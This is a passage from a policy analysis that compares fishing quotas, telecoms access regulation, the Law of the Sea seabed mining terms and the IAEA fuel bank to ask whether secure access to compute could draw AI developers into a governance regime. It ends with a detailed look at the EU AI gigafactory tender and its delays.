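Fishers still bought the insecure quotas but paid less for them, so none of this shows that insecurity kept people out of fishing. If a regime gives compute away, developers who distrust its promises can't respond by paying less. They would have to respond in some other way, such as planning less of their work around the compute or accepting fewer obligations. If a regime made compute allocations tradable, it could watch their lease and sale prices for signs of distrust.

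Insecurity should also reduce the value of compute by a smaller proportion, because compute loses value quickly even when access is secure. Suppose access to a particular set of machines is worth 100 this year and 40% less each year after that, as better chips appear. At 5% interest, its total present value is 233 if access is secure and 206 if there is a 10% yearly risk of losing it. The risk reduces the value by 12%, compared with two-thirds for the permanent fishing quota. If the provider promises to keep replacing the machines, though, access holds its value for longer and the reduction is closer to that for the quota.

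Illegal fishing leaves fewer fish for those with the right to catch them. This effect has no close equivalent for most data, because a developer that paid for a dataset can still use it after someone else pirates it. Piracy would matter mainly to a developer that had paid for exclusive use.

### Secure members may want different rules

Costello and Grainger (2015), in *Property Rights, Regulatory Capture, and Exploitation of Natural Resources*, argue that fisheries regulators, unlike the rule-setters discussed so far, respond to how secure users' rights are. A regulator sets the total catch, but the industry lobbies it and often has seats on the relevant council. Fishers who may soon lose their rights want a large catch now, because other people will be left with the depleted stocks. Fishers with secure rights prefer a smaller catch today, because they will still be there when the stocks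 recover.

Costello and Grainger tested this with data on large commercial fisheries around the world, roughly half of which had introduced stronger individual rights at different times. Regulators set significantly more cautious catch limits where fishers had these rights, especially for stocks with a history of overfishing. For example, the American surf clam and ocean quahog industry pressed for higher catch limits before individual quotas began in 1990 and for lower ones afterwards.

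Quota holders may also want a lower limit because scarcer clams sell for more. One shareholder asked the regulator to cut the limit so that owners could "get some economic benefit" from their rights, which fits either motive. Fisheries also didn't adopt individual rights at random, and the ones that adopted them may have been ready to manage their stocks more carefully anyway.

Similarly, one of the studies reviewed by Lawry and colleagues found that villagers in Somalia who expected outsiders to seize their land were clearing forest to grow as much as they could first. A developer that expects to lose its computing time might also rush to use it, spending it on training and putting off safety tests, which would defeat much of the purpose of a governed regime. It might also oppose rules whose benefits will come only after it has left. The rush wouldn't deplete the resource as overfishing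 does, because unused chip-hours are lost anyway and training on a dataset leaves it intact.

Members with secure access could cause a different problem, because they might resist the regime's efforts to attract more members. Fishers with permanent quotas gain from limiting the catch, and developers with permanent compute allocations would gain from excluding newcomers.

### Telecoms and the owner's incentive to build

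In telecoms, one company typically owns the network and others pay to use it, much as a computing centre owns machines that developers use. An EU regulation of 2000 required the established telephone companies to rent competitors the lines to people's homes at regulated prices. This made competitors' access more secure, but also changed what an owner could expect to earn from building new lines.

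An invented example shows how guaranteeing competitors access to a network can stop it from being built. The network costs 100 to build and will earn 180 if demand is strong or 60 if it is weak, with equal chances of each. The expected return is 120, so the owner builds. Now suppose a regulator makes the owner rent to competitors at prices that limit its earnings to 120 when demand is strong. When demand is weak, the competitors rent less and the owner still earns only 60. The expected return falls to 90, so the owner doesn't build and the competitors have no network to use.

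Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied how access regulation affected investment by more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries over ten years. They measured regulation by counting the legal measures that helped competitors use the established company's network. Stronger access rules reduced investment by the established companies and also by individual competitors, which had less need to build lines when they could rent them. Grajek and Röller put the total loss at about €16.4 billion over the decade.

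They also found that regulators made access easier after the established companies had invested more. This is a form of hold-up in which the owner is the victim, because once the owner has laid the cables, a regulator can get consumers cheaper service by worsening the owner's terms.

The €16.4 billion figure depends on how well Grajek and Röller's statistical model separates the effect of regulation on investment from the effect of investment on regulation. They found no significant effect of regulation on investment until they allowed for the reverse effect. They also didn't assess whether consumers were better off overall, and lower prices may have been worth some lost investment. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's established operator, had an interest in the result, and Grajek and Röller (2011) state in their slides for a seminar in Vienna that the company "initiated and supported" the paper.

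Grajek and Röller also describe the "investment ladder" argument, in which new companies first rent lines, build up a customer base, and then construct their own networks as the rental price rises. Other research is divided. Bouckaert and colleagues (2010) found that competition through rented access slowed the spread of broadband in OECD countries between 2003 and 2008, while Lee and colleagues (2011), using data for 2000 to 2008, found that access obligations sped it up. Both studies measured how many people had broadband, which can rise without new networks if existing lines become cheaper to use. *Speeding Up the Internet* (Briglauer, Cambini and Grajek, 2018) examines how access rules for old copper lines and new fibre ones together affect investment in fibre.

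Computing centres constantly have this overlap between generations, because chips go out of date much faster than telephone lines. This gives their owners some protection against a regulator that imposes poor terms, since they must accept those terms only until the machines need replacing and can then decline to buy new ones. Developers would keep their guaranteed access, but to increasingly obsolete hardware. A promise of access over several years is therefore worth much more if someone has also promised to pay for the upgrades.

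The danger of discouraging investment is greatest where private investors pay for the computers. A public centre can buy computers with tax money even if they will never earn a profit, though its funders may still lose interest if outside users hold permanent claims on most of the capacity. A company that must share a dataset with its rivals can still use all of it, but it loses exclusivity and so has less reason to collect the next one.

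In the telecoms study, stronger access rules led each competitor to invest less but increased competitors' total investment, which is possible only if there were more competitors. Secure access seems to have brought more companies into the market while making each less likely to build its own infrastructure.

If AI developers responded in the same way, better guarantees could raise membership of a regime and reduce how much each member invests. Lower investment was a drawback for telecoms regulators who wanted rival networks, but the organisers of an AI regime might welcome it, because a developer that never builds its own data centre has weaker alternatives to membership and more reason to keep to the rules.

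## Treaties that promised access to seabed minerals and nuclear fuel

The people and companies in those studies had mostly already decided to take part. The closest precedent for a government that refused is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States would not sign it, and President Ronald Reagan gave the lack of "assured access" to seabed minerals as one of his reasons. In 1994, other governments agreed to rewrite most of the terms he had objected to, so we can see which countries joined once the terms improved.

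Potato-shaped nodules on the deep ocean floor contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Miners are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which lies between Hawaii and Mexico, outside any country's jurisdiction. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared such resources the "common heritage of mankind", though governments did not agree on what that meant.

### How Part XI would have allocated mining sites

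Under Part XI of the convention, an International Seabed Authority would control mining in these areas. Private companies would mine alongside the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm. The United States had itself proposed this "parallel system" in 1976 to win over developing countries, which wanted to mine the seabed and not just collect royalties. GAO's *Impediments To U.S. Involvement In Deep Ocean Mining Can Be Overcome* (1982), an audit that the US Comptroller General prepared for Congress, describes how a company would have obtained a site under the 1981 draft:

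1. The company would pay to explore an area large enough for two mines. The Authority would reserve one of the two sites for its own side of the system.
2. A Legal and Technical Commission would check the company's finances, technical ability and acceptance of the Authority's policies.
3. The Authority's Council, made up of 36 states, would approve a plan of work, which gave the company the exclusive right to explore the other site. If the Commission had recommended approval, the Council could refuse only by consensus.
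4. Before mining, the company would need a share of a worldwide production limit.

The production limit was meant to protect developing countries that mined the same metals on land, and it depended on growth in the world's nickel consumption. If consumption grew by 30,000 tonnes a year, the limit for all seabed mines together would be 150,000 tonnes when mining began, equal to the previous five years' growth. Ten years later it would be 330,000 tonnes, because the formula added 60% of the growth since mining began. GAO expected the limit to allow at most 15 mines over 20 years. Five Western consortia would probably need at least two each, and the Enterprise was sure of one, leaving no more than four for everyone else.

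A conference would review the whole system 15 years after the first commercial production. If it failed to agree on changes within five years, it could adopt amendments by a two-thirds vote in the sixth year, subject to ratification by two-thirds of the members. These amendments could not alter existing contracts. The companies did not expect their first mines to repay the cost of developing the technology. They hoped to earn a fair return from the second or third, which the convention protected least.

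### The American refusal

On 29 January 1982 Reagan sent his negotiators back to the talks with six conditions for the treaty (Reagan Library 1982). It had to avoid deterring seabed mining, assure access for "current and future qualified entities", give the United States a fair role in decisions, and allow no amendment to take effect without US approval. It also had to avoid setting bad precedents for other international organisations and be likely to pass the Senate. Reagan thought the last condition ruled out funding national liberation movements or forcing companies to transfer their technology.

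GAO published its audit five days later, after interviewing the four consortia with American members, as well as bankers, officials and environmental groups. The consortia objected to the terms on access to first and later sites, money they had already spent, production limits, technology transfer and the settlement of disputes. GAO disagreed with them about access to the first sites. It considered outright guarantees "unrealistic" because no country owned the seabed, and it thought clear, non-political criteria for judging applications would be enough. It took the objections about production limits and later sites more seriously.

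Consortium officials estimated that they had cut their seabed mining budgets by 75%. One consortium had gone from about $25 million a year to $5 million, and another, which had spent $50 million in total, had stopped altogether. GAO mainly blamed the draft treaty, but it also mentioned poor metal prices and high interest rates. The officials were lobbying for changes to the treaty, so they had a reason to blame it. The figures show that investment fell sharply while access was uncertain, but not how much of the fall the uncertainty caused.

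The bankers told GAO that they would lend only if miners had guaranteed tenure of their sites and freedom from arbitrary political interference, and that the draft treaty offered neither. They were equally unwilling to lend to miners relying on American law alone. Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 so that US companies could explore, and eventually mine, while the treaty talks continued. The government was also negotiating an agreement with other mining states to respect one another's claims, but a state outside the agreement could still mine the claimed sites.

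Staying out of the treaty would therefore also have left American companies with insecure access, so insecurity alone was a weak reason to refuse it. Even Reagan's representative at the talks thought the United States would probably have no seabed mining industry unless it signed a treaty.

Companies also disagreed about the terms. *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom of the High Seas"* (Van Dyke and Yuen, 1982) quotes a Kennecott director who predicted that an earlier draft of the treaty would end American ocean mining, and a Royal Dutch/Shell official who called a later draft "probably the best that can be achieved".

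At the spring 1982 session, negotiators agreed to protect companies that had already explored sites to some extent, by giving them a preferred place among applicants. Northcutt Ely, a lawyer who testified to Congress at the request of the National Ocean Industries Association, compared this to "a priority in line for the guillotine". In testimony held in the Reagan Library's *Law of the Sea* (1982) file, he pointed out that a company would still have to hand over one of its two sites and would lose the protection if its government did not ratify. He also warned that companies entering later might get contracts lasting only ten years. At a 10% discount rate, a mine that costs $1 billion has to earn about $163 million a year to break even over ten years, compared with $117 million over 20.

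Ely was arguing for one side, but acknowledged that some European companies were willing to work under the treaty. He attributed this to their other businesses and their ties to their governments, which in Britain's case had subsidised seabed mining. If he was right, similar companies could accept or reject the same access terms for reasons largely unrelated to how secure those terms were.

The conference adopted the convention on 30 April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. In a second statement held by the Reagan Library, dated 9 July, Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. He listed five problems with the mining provisions:

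- They would deter seabed mining.
- The United States would have too little say in decisions.
- Amendments could bind it without its approval.
- Companies would have to transfer technology, and national liberation movements might share in the benefits.
- Future qualified miners had no assured access.

The last of these was about whether later applicants would get sites at all, not whether established miners would lose theirs. Reagan also conceded that world demand did not yet justify commercial seabed mining and that nobody knew when it would. A government that expects no mining for years loses little by staying out and waiting for better terms. Uncertain access was clearly one of Reagan's reasons, but his statement does not show that secure access alone would have persuaded him to sign.

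### The terms improve in 1994

In July 1994, a few months before the convention came into force, governments adopted an Implementation Agreement that replaced much of Part XI.

| Subject | 1982 convention | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an application that the Commission recommends | Needs a consensus in the Council | Needs two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in each of its chambers |
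| Production | Limit tied to nickel consumption | No such limit |
| Review after 15 years | Amendments could change the system for all members | Those review provisions no longer apply |
| Technology | Compulsory sale on "fair and reasonable" terms | No compulsory sale |
| American seat on the Council | Not guaranteed by name | Guaranteed if the United States joins |
| Second site for the Authority | Required | Still required |

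Rejecting an application became slightly easier, since it required two-thirds of the Council rather than a consensus. But access became more secure, mainly because the Agreement removed ways of restricting it later and gave industrial states more control over decisions. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*, which argues for American membership, explains that the Agreement divided the Council into chambers representing different interests, each able to block a decision. The United States would also have a guaranteed seat on a finance committee that works by consensus, giving it an effective veto over the Authority's budget.

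Germany and Britain had also refused to sign in 1982, but Germany joined in 1994 and Britain in 1997. Australia joined in 1994, Italy in 1995, and France, Japan and the Netherlands in 1996. These accessions are the best evidence in the seabed case that improved terms can increase participation.

But the Agreement changed so many terms at once that we cannot tell how much secure access contributed. The convention was also about to take effect with or without the industrial states, which gave them a reason to join so they could influence the Authority. Commercial mining was still far off, so accepting the convention's mining rules carried little risk. They also wanted its rules on navigation and coastal waters anyway.

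The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, and President Bill Clinton sent it and the convention to the Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to block approval. By then opponents objected more to international control and to sharing revenue from oil and gas on the outer continental shelf than to insecure access to mining sites. Many also thought the United States already had the convention's navigation rights under customary international law.

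Some of the original critics changed their minds. Ken Adelman, who had lobbied allies against the convention for the Reagan administration, later supported joining and wrote that "virtually all the barnacles" had gone, as UNCLOS Debate reports. But meeting the negotiators' objections did not win over the senators whose votes the treaty needed.

### The American route around the Authority

The Authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001 but has not finished its rules for commercial mining. Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* reports that drafting began in 2014 and that companies pay to explore without knowing what rules will govern any later mining. The Authority's 2026 annual session ended without agreement on the rules, according to Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau*, and more than 45 states now want a moratorium.

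Uncertainty about mining rights evidently did not stop companies from taking exploration contracts, perhaps because exploring is much cheaper than building a mine and keeps a place for later. Alberts and Alegría count 32 such contracts in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, including one that its contractor has given up. But no company has applied to the Authority for the right to mine commercially. This fits the view that insecure access discourages the larger investment, although commercial seabed mining has not begun under any other rules either.

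In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 Act. Soon afterwards a US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the Act. At least half a dozen other companies then applied too. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas that companies have requested or obtained from the United States are about half as large as those under the Authority's contracts, and some of the claims overlap.

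In January 2026 NOAA began accepting a single application for both exploration and commercial mining. The Metals Company applied the next day and enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of this area overlaps sites that two of the company's other subsidiaries hold under contracts with the Authority.

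By mid-November 2026, NOAA had not issued a commercial mining permit to anyone. A decision on The Metals Company's application is expected in mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that this decision will settle only whether NOAA certifies the application, and that an environmental review and further public comments would follow. Mathlouthi's *The plume carries no flag* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the United States has begun to license commercial recovery.

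The Metals Company is trying to keep both routes open. After it turned to the United States, the Authority began investigating whether the company's subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga had broken their contracts. In June 2026 the subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July the tribunal's seabed chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case*, 2026), but let the investigation continue (Hong, *Before Exploitation Begins*, 2026). Two days later the Authority's Council extended the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's contract by five years, according to a Nauru government account published by PINA, a Pacific news agency.

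The Metals Company's chief executive argues in *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) that its two subsidiaries spent hundreds of millions of dollars "on the promise of a fair regulatory framework". This is a litigant's account of its own motives. The years of delay gave the company a reason to look elsewhere, but the American government also made the alternative much more attractive in 2025, so the company's case can't show which mattered more.

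The American route has its own uncertainties. Conservation groups sued NOAA in September over its certification of a separate exploration application from the company, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Legal 500 also warns that courts in other countries may not accept that the United States can license mining of the international seabed. The route may not free a miner from international obligations either. Mathlouthi argues that customary law imposes duties to prevent pollution even on states outside the convention.

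### Assured supply of nuclear fuel

Governments promised other states a secure supply of nuclear fuel partly so that those states would not build their own enrichment plants. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The centrifuges that make this fuel can also enrich uranium to the roughly 90% typical of weapons, so an enrichment plant brings a state closer to a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban enrichment for peaceful purposes, and many states regard enrichment as part of the "inalienable right" to nuclear energy that the treaty recognises.

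Some states had reason to distrust foreign suppliers. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress made nuclear exports conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. India refused the inspections, American supply ended, and France took over as supplier in 1982. The United States was responding to a weapons risk, but from India's point of view a supplier had changed the terms after the reactors were running.

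In the 1970s, Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but it received no enriched uranium from the company after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich at home. They have an obvious interest in that explanation, because Iran hid its early enrichment work from inspectors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed its fuel bank for interruptions of this kind. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million in 2006 if governments contributed another $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and it opened in 2019 at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the stock of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for the full core of one large reactor. A state can buy from it under these conditions:

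- Its supply has failed in exceptional circumstances, and it cannot get fuel from the market, another government or any other source.
- It has an agreement that puts all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA inspection.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared material, and the board has no unresolved inspection issue concerning it.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request to buy uranium from the agency's fuel bank qualifies. The buyer pays the market price in advance so that the IAEA can replace what it sells. A manufacturer must still turn the uranium into fuel assemblies for the buyer's reactor, so the bank can't help if the interruption is in manufacturing. The bank is in Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the IAEA has had to arrange transit through Russia and China.

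No state is publicly known to have drawn on the bank, so nobody has seen the IAEA judge a disputed request. The lack of withdrawals doesn't mean the bank has failed, because a reserve can reassure buyers without releasing anything, and the commercial market has generally been reliable.

Some states thought the bank offered too little. A country with several reactors would soon use it up, and a state in dispute with the inspectors could lose its eligibility just when suppliers were also cutting it off. India and Iran, the two countries with the best-known grievances, would not qualify today, because India does not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities and Iran has unresolved disputes with the IAEA.

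In 2006 six supplier countries proposed backup fuel supplies for states that did not pursue enrichment. Many developing countries saw such schemes as a threat to their rights, and feared a permanent divide between states allowed to make fuel and states that had to buy it. The IAEA's bank does not require a state to give up enrichment, but suspicion remained. The board approved the bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had all developed enrichment technology.

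The United Arab Emirates, often cited as the model for giving up enrichment, renounced it in 2009, ten years before the fuel bank opened. It did so in its own law and in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, then bought fuel from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. The Emirates also gave the bank $10 million, so its leaders presumably thought a reserve was useful, but by then they had already decided not to enrich.

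### Whether better guarantees brought anyone in

Only the seabed treaty gained members after its terms improved. Germany and Britain had refused the 1982 terms and accepted the 1994 ones, and the new terms very likely played a part. The fuel bank has no members, so the nearest test is whether states gave up plans to enrich uranium because of it. No state has publicly given the bank as its reason for doing so. Some may have quietly decided never to start enriching, but the low cost of buying fuel abroad would explain that just as well.

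The two guarantees also dealt with different problems. In 1994, negotiators changed the seabed terms that had kept particular governments out. The fuel bank didn't change the ordinary terms of supply, but added insurance against a rare failure. This insurance is of little use to a state that already trusts the market, or to one that wants enrichment for prestige or weapons. It could matter most to a state that is willing to buy its fuel but fears a political cut-off, provided that the same dispute doesn't also make it ineligible. A compute reserve modelled on the fuel bank would have the same problem if the developers most afraid of losing access were the least likely to meet its conditions.

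## Public computing capacity and the European gigafactory tender

Governments have also begun to make long-term commitments on computing capacity. The largest is the EU's tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, which at full size would be several times larger than Europe's biggest public AI machine. Consortia of companies will raise the money and build and run the sites. EuroHPC JU and national governments will buy some of the computing time for researchers, public bodies and businesses.

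Builders have to decide whether to spend billions of euros without knowing how much capacity the public side will eventually buy, which affects whether the capacity will be built at all. Users, including AI developers, can't yet tell how much capacity they will get or on what terms, and this affects whether an offer of compute could persuade a developer to accept obligations.

### How the public purchase works

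The regulation behind the tender allowed the EU to support a site either by paying part of the cost of the computers up front or by promising to buy time on them later. Guidance that EuroHPC JU published before the launch would have let each bidder choose. The final terms, in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), offer only the second option, an offtake commitment, in which a buyer promises in advance to purchase a stated amount of capacity over several years.

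A winning consortium will sign a six-and-a-half-year framework contract and a first purchase contract. It then has up to 18 months to open the site. Once the site passes a technical audit, the public buyers pay in instalments for five years. In a second phase, the consortium would add machines and the public buyers would purchase more computing time under new contracts.

| | Lot 1 (medium sites) | Lot 2 (large sites) |
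|---|---|---|
| Planned number of winners | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in phase one | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips in phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU purchases per site, phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU purchases per site, phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The chip numbers are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful machine in the EU's existing AI Factories, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. Across all seven sites, the EU would spend €1 billion in phase one and up to €4 billion in phase two. National governments must at least match this, so total public spending could reach €10 billion.

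In each phase, EU purchases also can't exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. With matching national money, public purchases can equal about a third of the equipment bill. A government that wants to buy more than the EU does must comply with the EU's rules on state aid. The consortium pays for everything else, including the building, electricity and staff.

EuroHPC JU estimates that each site needs at least €4–5 billion in investment. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a Lot 2 consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment alone. The EU's €5 billion total is therefore a maximum, and the EU will contribute less if the sites are closer to the estimated size.

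Delayed payment also reduces the value of public purchases of computing time to builders. Suppose a Lot 2 consortium spends €1.2 billion on equipment in phase one and sells €400 million of computing time to the EU and its host government. The money arrives quarterly over five years, starting when the site opens 18 months after signature. At a 10% discount rate, the payments are worth about €273 million at signature. The earlier guidance would have increased offtake payments to allow for the builder's cost of capital, but the tender limits purchases to 17% of equipment costs. The builder still has to find the construction money itself, though having a reliable customer should help it borrow.

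### What builders cannot count on

Only phase one has firm funding. EU governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which would pay for phase two. The EU would then have to set up a successor to EuroHPC JU, adopt a work programme and release the funds. Bidders therefore don't know which body will be their customer in phase two, or whether it will have any money.

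Consortia have to plan for phase two even though its funding is uncertain. Each bid must include a binding roadmap to full size and prices for the whole contract. The phase two price, adjusted for the performance of newer chips, can't be higher than the original one. Lot 2 sites need roughly 20–50 megawatts of power for phase one and at least 150 for phase two. A consortium has 12 months to expand once the phase two funding arrives, so it may have to arrange the larger power supply well before it knows whether it will get the money.

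Suppose a builder can spend an extra €100 million now on land and a grid connection big enough for phase two. The investment will be worth €150 million if the public money arrives, but only €30 million otherwise. To break even, the builder needs a 58% chance of the public money arriving. If private customers would rent most of the extra capacity anyway, the investment might be worth €90 million without public money, and a 17% chance would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show why doubts about the EU budget matter most to a builder that also doubts private demand.

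National funding is also uncertain. According to the slides for EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), governments' pledges become binding only six weeks before bidding closes. Under the original deadline of 12 November, governments had until 1 October to commit, nine weeks after the tender opened. Bidders therefore had to prepare most of their bids before finding out how much their host country would pay.

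Many foreign companies are eligible to join a consortium. Members can come from any OECD country, from countries associated with the EU's research and digital programmes, and from others that have signed suitable technology agreements. But the coordinator must be under EU control, and the site's operator must be established in a member state. According to the information session, a consortium also needs average annual turnover above €200 million and recent experience building and running an AI data centre of at least 5 megawatts.

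After the contract is signed, a Public Governance Body made up of representatives of the European Commission and the governments buying computing time will oversee each site. It must approve any substantial change in the site's ownership, finances or purpose, so an investor that wants to sell a controlling stake will need permission from the public buyers. This protects the buyers from a takeover but makes it harder for investors to leave if the terms worsen.

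### What users may get

The public buyers will hold the contracts with the builders and can allocate their computing time, resell it or license it to others. Under the earlier guidance, each government manages its own share. A startup's access will therefore depend on the rules its government or the EU sets, even if the builder keeps every promise.

Eighteen countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to The Brussels Times. The Netherlands is not among them, so a Dutch startup would probably have to apply for the EU's share or pay commercial rates. Countries that don't host a site can also buy computing time later, so the national shares may change.

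The amount of computing time depends on the prices in the winning bids. At an illustrative €2 per chip-hour, €400 million would buy 200 million hours, or about 4,600 chips running continuously for five years. That is 11% of the smallest permitted Lot 2 site. At €4 per chip-hour, the same money would buy half as much. If all seven sites received their full phase one support, €2 billion of public money would buy the equivalent of about 23,000 chips at the lower price. Phase one of the tender might therefore give public users roughly the capacity of another JUPITER, with the rest of the new capacity going to commercial customers.

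Much of this time won't be for training models. In Lot 1, half of the initial public purchase is for ready-made AI services, such as existing models that a ministry or small company can use without AI specialists. The other half is for platforms on which developers can train and adapt their own models, including direct access to the machines. In Lot 2, 40% is for ready-made services and 60% is for platforms. The buyers can vary these proportions slightly in the first contract and freely in later ones.

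Large training runs also need thousands of chips at the same time, and a developer can't substitute the same number of chip-hours spread over a year. Under the tender, builders are expected to provide a single large allocation when a public buyer needs one, but only "on a best-efforts basis". A company planning to train a large model is therefore less sure of getting the compute it needs than one that wants to use an existing model.

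It's also unclear how open the sites will be. The tender describes a global user base, screened for security risks, while the June slides limited users to those from "like-minded countries". The tender overrides the slides, which were not legally binding. Foreign users whose access raises security concerns will need approval from the Public Governance Body, and the screening applies even to customers of a commercial cloud company that rents part of a site.

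### From 76 expressions of interest to actual bids

In 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories. Science|Business reported that they were not binding and proposed 60 sites in 16 member states. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, recently gave the number as 77 and said that the Commission had expected only four or five.

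The timetable has slipped repeatedly since then.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2025 | The Commission at one point aims to select sites by the end of the year |
| Before the launch | EuroHPC JU plans to open bidding in February 2026 or later |
| 30 July 2026 | Bidding opens for both lots, with a deadline of 12 November |
| 22 October 2026 | News reports give a new deadline of 3 December |
| 5 November 2026 | EuroHPC JU moves Lot 1 to 4 February 2027 and keeps Lot 2 at 3 December |
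| Later report, unconfirmed | Lot 2 moves to 30 December |

The 30 December date comes from El Derecho, a Spanish legal publication. On 24 November, EuroHPC JU's own page still listed 3 December for Lot 2.

Nobody yet knows how many of the original groups will bid. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026), based on a report by the news agency Europa Press, linked the October extension to a lack of bids. Its unnamed sources may well have been right that nobody had applied, but bidders still had three weeks, and a consortium has little reason to submit a multi-billion-euro bid early, especially while governments are still deciding how much to contribute. When EuroHPC JU changed the dates in November, it also told everyone with a draft or submitted bid to start again in a new online form, so any earlier count would now be out of date.

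The difference between the 76 expressions of interest and the eventual number of bids would be a poor measure of how many companies had lost interest. An expression of interest cost much less than a bid, and only seven bids can win. The Commission also encouraged interested companies to bid together. Portugal, for example, has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

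### Explanations for the delay

National budgets are the best-documented cause of the Lot 1 delay. EuroHPC JU said it moved the deadline so that member states could complete their budget procedures and commit funds. Virkkunen told journalists on 9 November that governments had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts. Both the Commission and EuroHPC JU would prefer this explanation to weak interest, but it fits the tight timetable for national pledges. El Derecho reports that the Lot 2 deadline was extended for a different reason, to give bidders more time to prepare.

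Three unnamed participants in the application process said the industry was becoming sceptical about the business model, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which summarises an article it attributes to a news site called Reporter. Industry experts told Reporter that very few companies wanted to rent computing power to train their own models, and that the amount of public funding was still uncertain. The tender documents support the point about funding. But the summary also claims that public funds cover only the chips, whereas EuroHPC JU's earlier guidance includes memory, storage, networking, cooling and software.

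The 50/50 split in Lot 1 applies only to the time that public bodies buy, and separates development platforms from ready-made services. The second-hand account also wrongly describes it as a requirement to divide a site's computing power equally between training models and using them. These worries may be genuine, but an account with errors like these isn't strong evidence of how bidders in general see the tender.

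Outside analysts also question demand. The experts quoted in *The AI Gigafactory* saw no attractive business case and described "anaemic industry demand". In a policy brief, interface, a think tank, argues that the plan focuses on a shortage of computing power and neglects who will use it. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, thinks Europe will struggle to do what other data centres do and fill a site with one large AI laboratory. It recommends serving many smaller customers and offering them training and support as well as machines.

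The tender addresses this problem by letting large foreign companies rent capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a Commission estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of European demand for data centres by 2028. Renting to them could make the sites profitable but would do little to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology. A builder with a contract from one of them would also need to worry less about phase two.

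Some companies are investing in data centres without waiting for the EU. Mistral, the French AI developer, announced a $1.2 billion data centre investment in Sweden and raised hundreds of millions of euros for another site near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. These decisions show that Europe's best-known AI developer has a good alternative to the gigafactories, though it might still rent time at one once it opens.

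The Czech company České Radiokomunikace (CRA) is more informative because it wants to bid but is building without waiting for the outcome. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that work on its data centre near Prague has begun and that the site will operate even if the bid fails. CRA's Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the project, complained to Lupa.cz in *Sliby vs. realita* about unexpected delays and asked for predictability and clear rules. So far, CRA has continued to invest and still wants to bid despite the uncertainty, though the uncertainty may affect how far the company expands.

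CRA also says it has agreements with future customers. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise together want tens of megawatts. Multiverse is also a member of the Spanish consortium, so adding up the customers claimed by different bidders could count some demand twice. Firm contracts would be much better evidence of demand than letters of intent, which commit a customer to little.

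A general retreat by industry looks unlikely, because new bidders are still appearing. In November, Nokia, the cloud company Nscale and the Swedish telecoms company Telia launched a consortium for the Nordic and Baltic countries in response to the tender, according to ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium*. Governments seem to be the main cause of the delays, while weak demand and unfunded promises are more likely to determine which consortia bid and how much they build.

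Once the winners are public, the size of their first phase will be a better sign of confidence than the number of bids. A builder that has doubts about phase two can still take part by installing the minimum number of chips and spending little on expansion. Plans for phase two will be less revealing, because bidders score more points for promising more chips and may expect that they won't have to deliver them without public money.

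### Computing time already on offer

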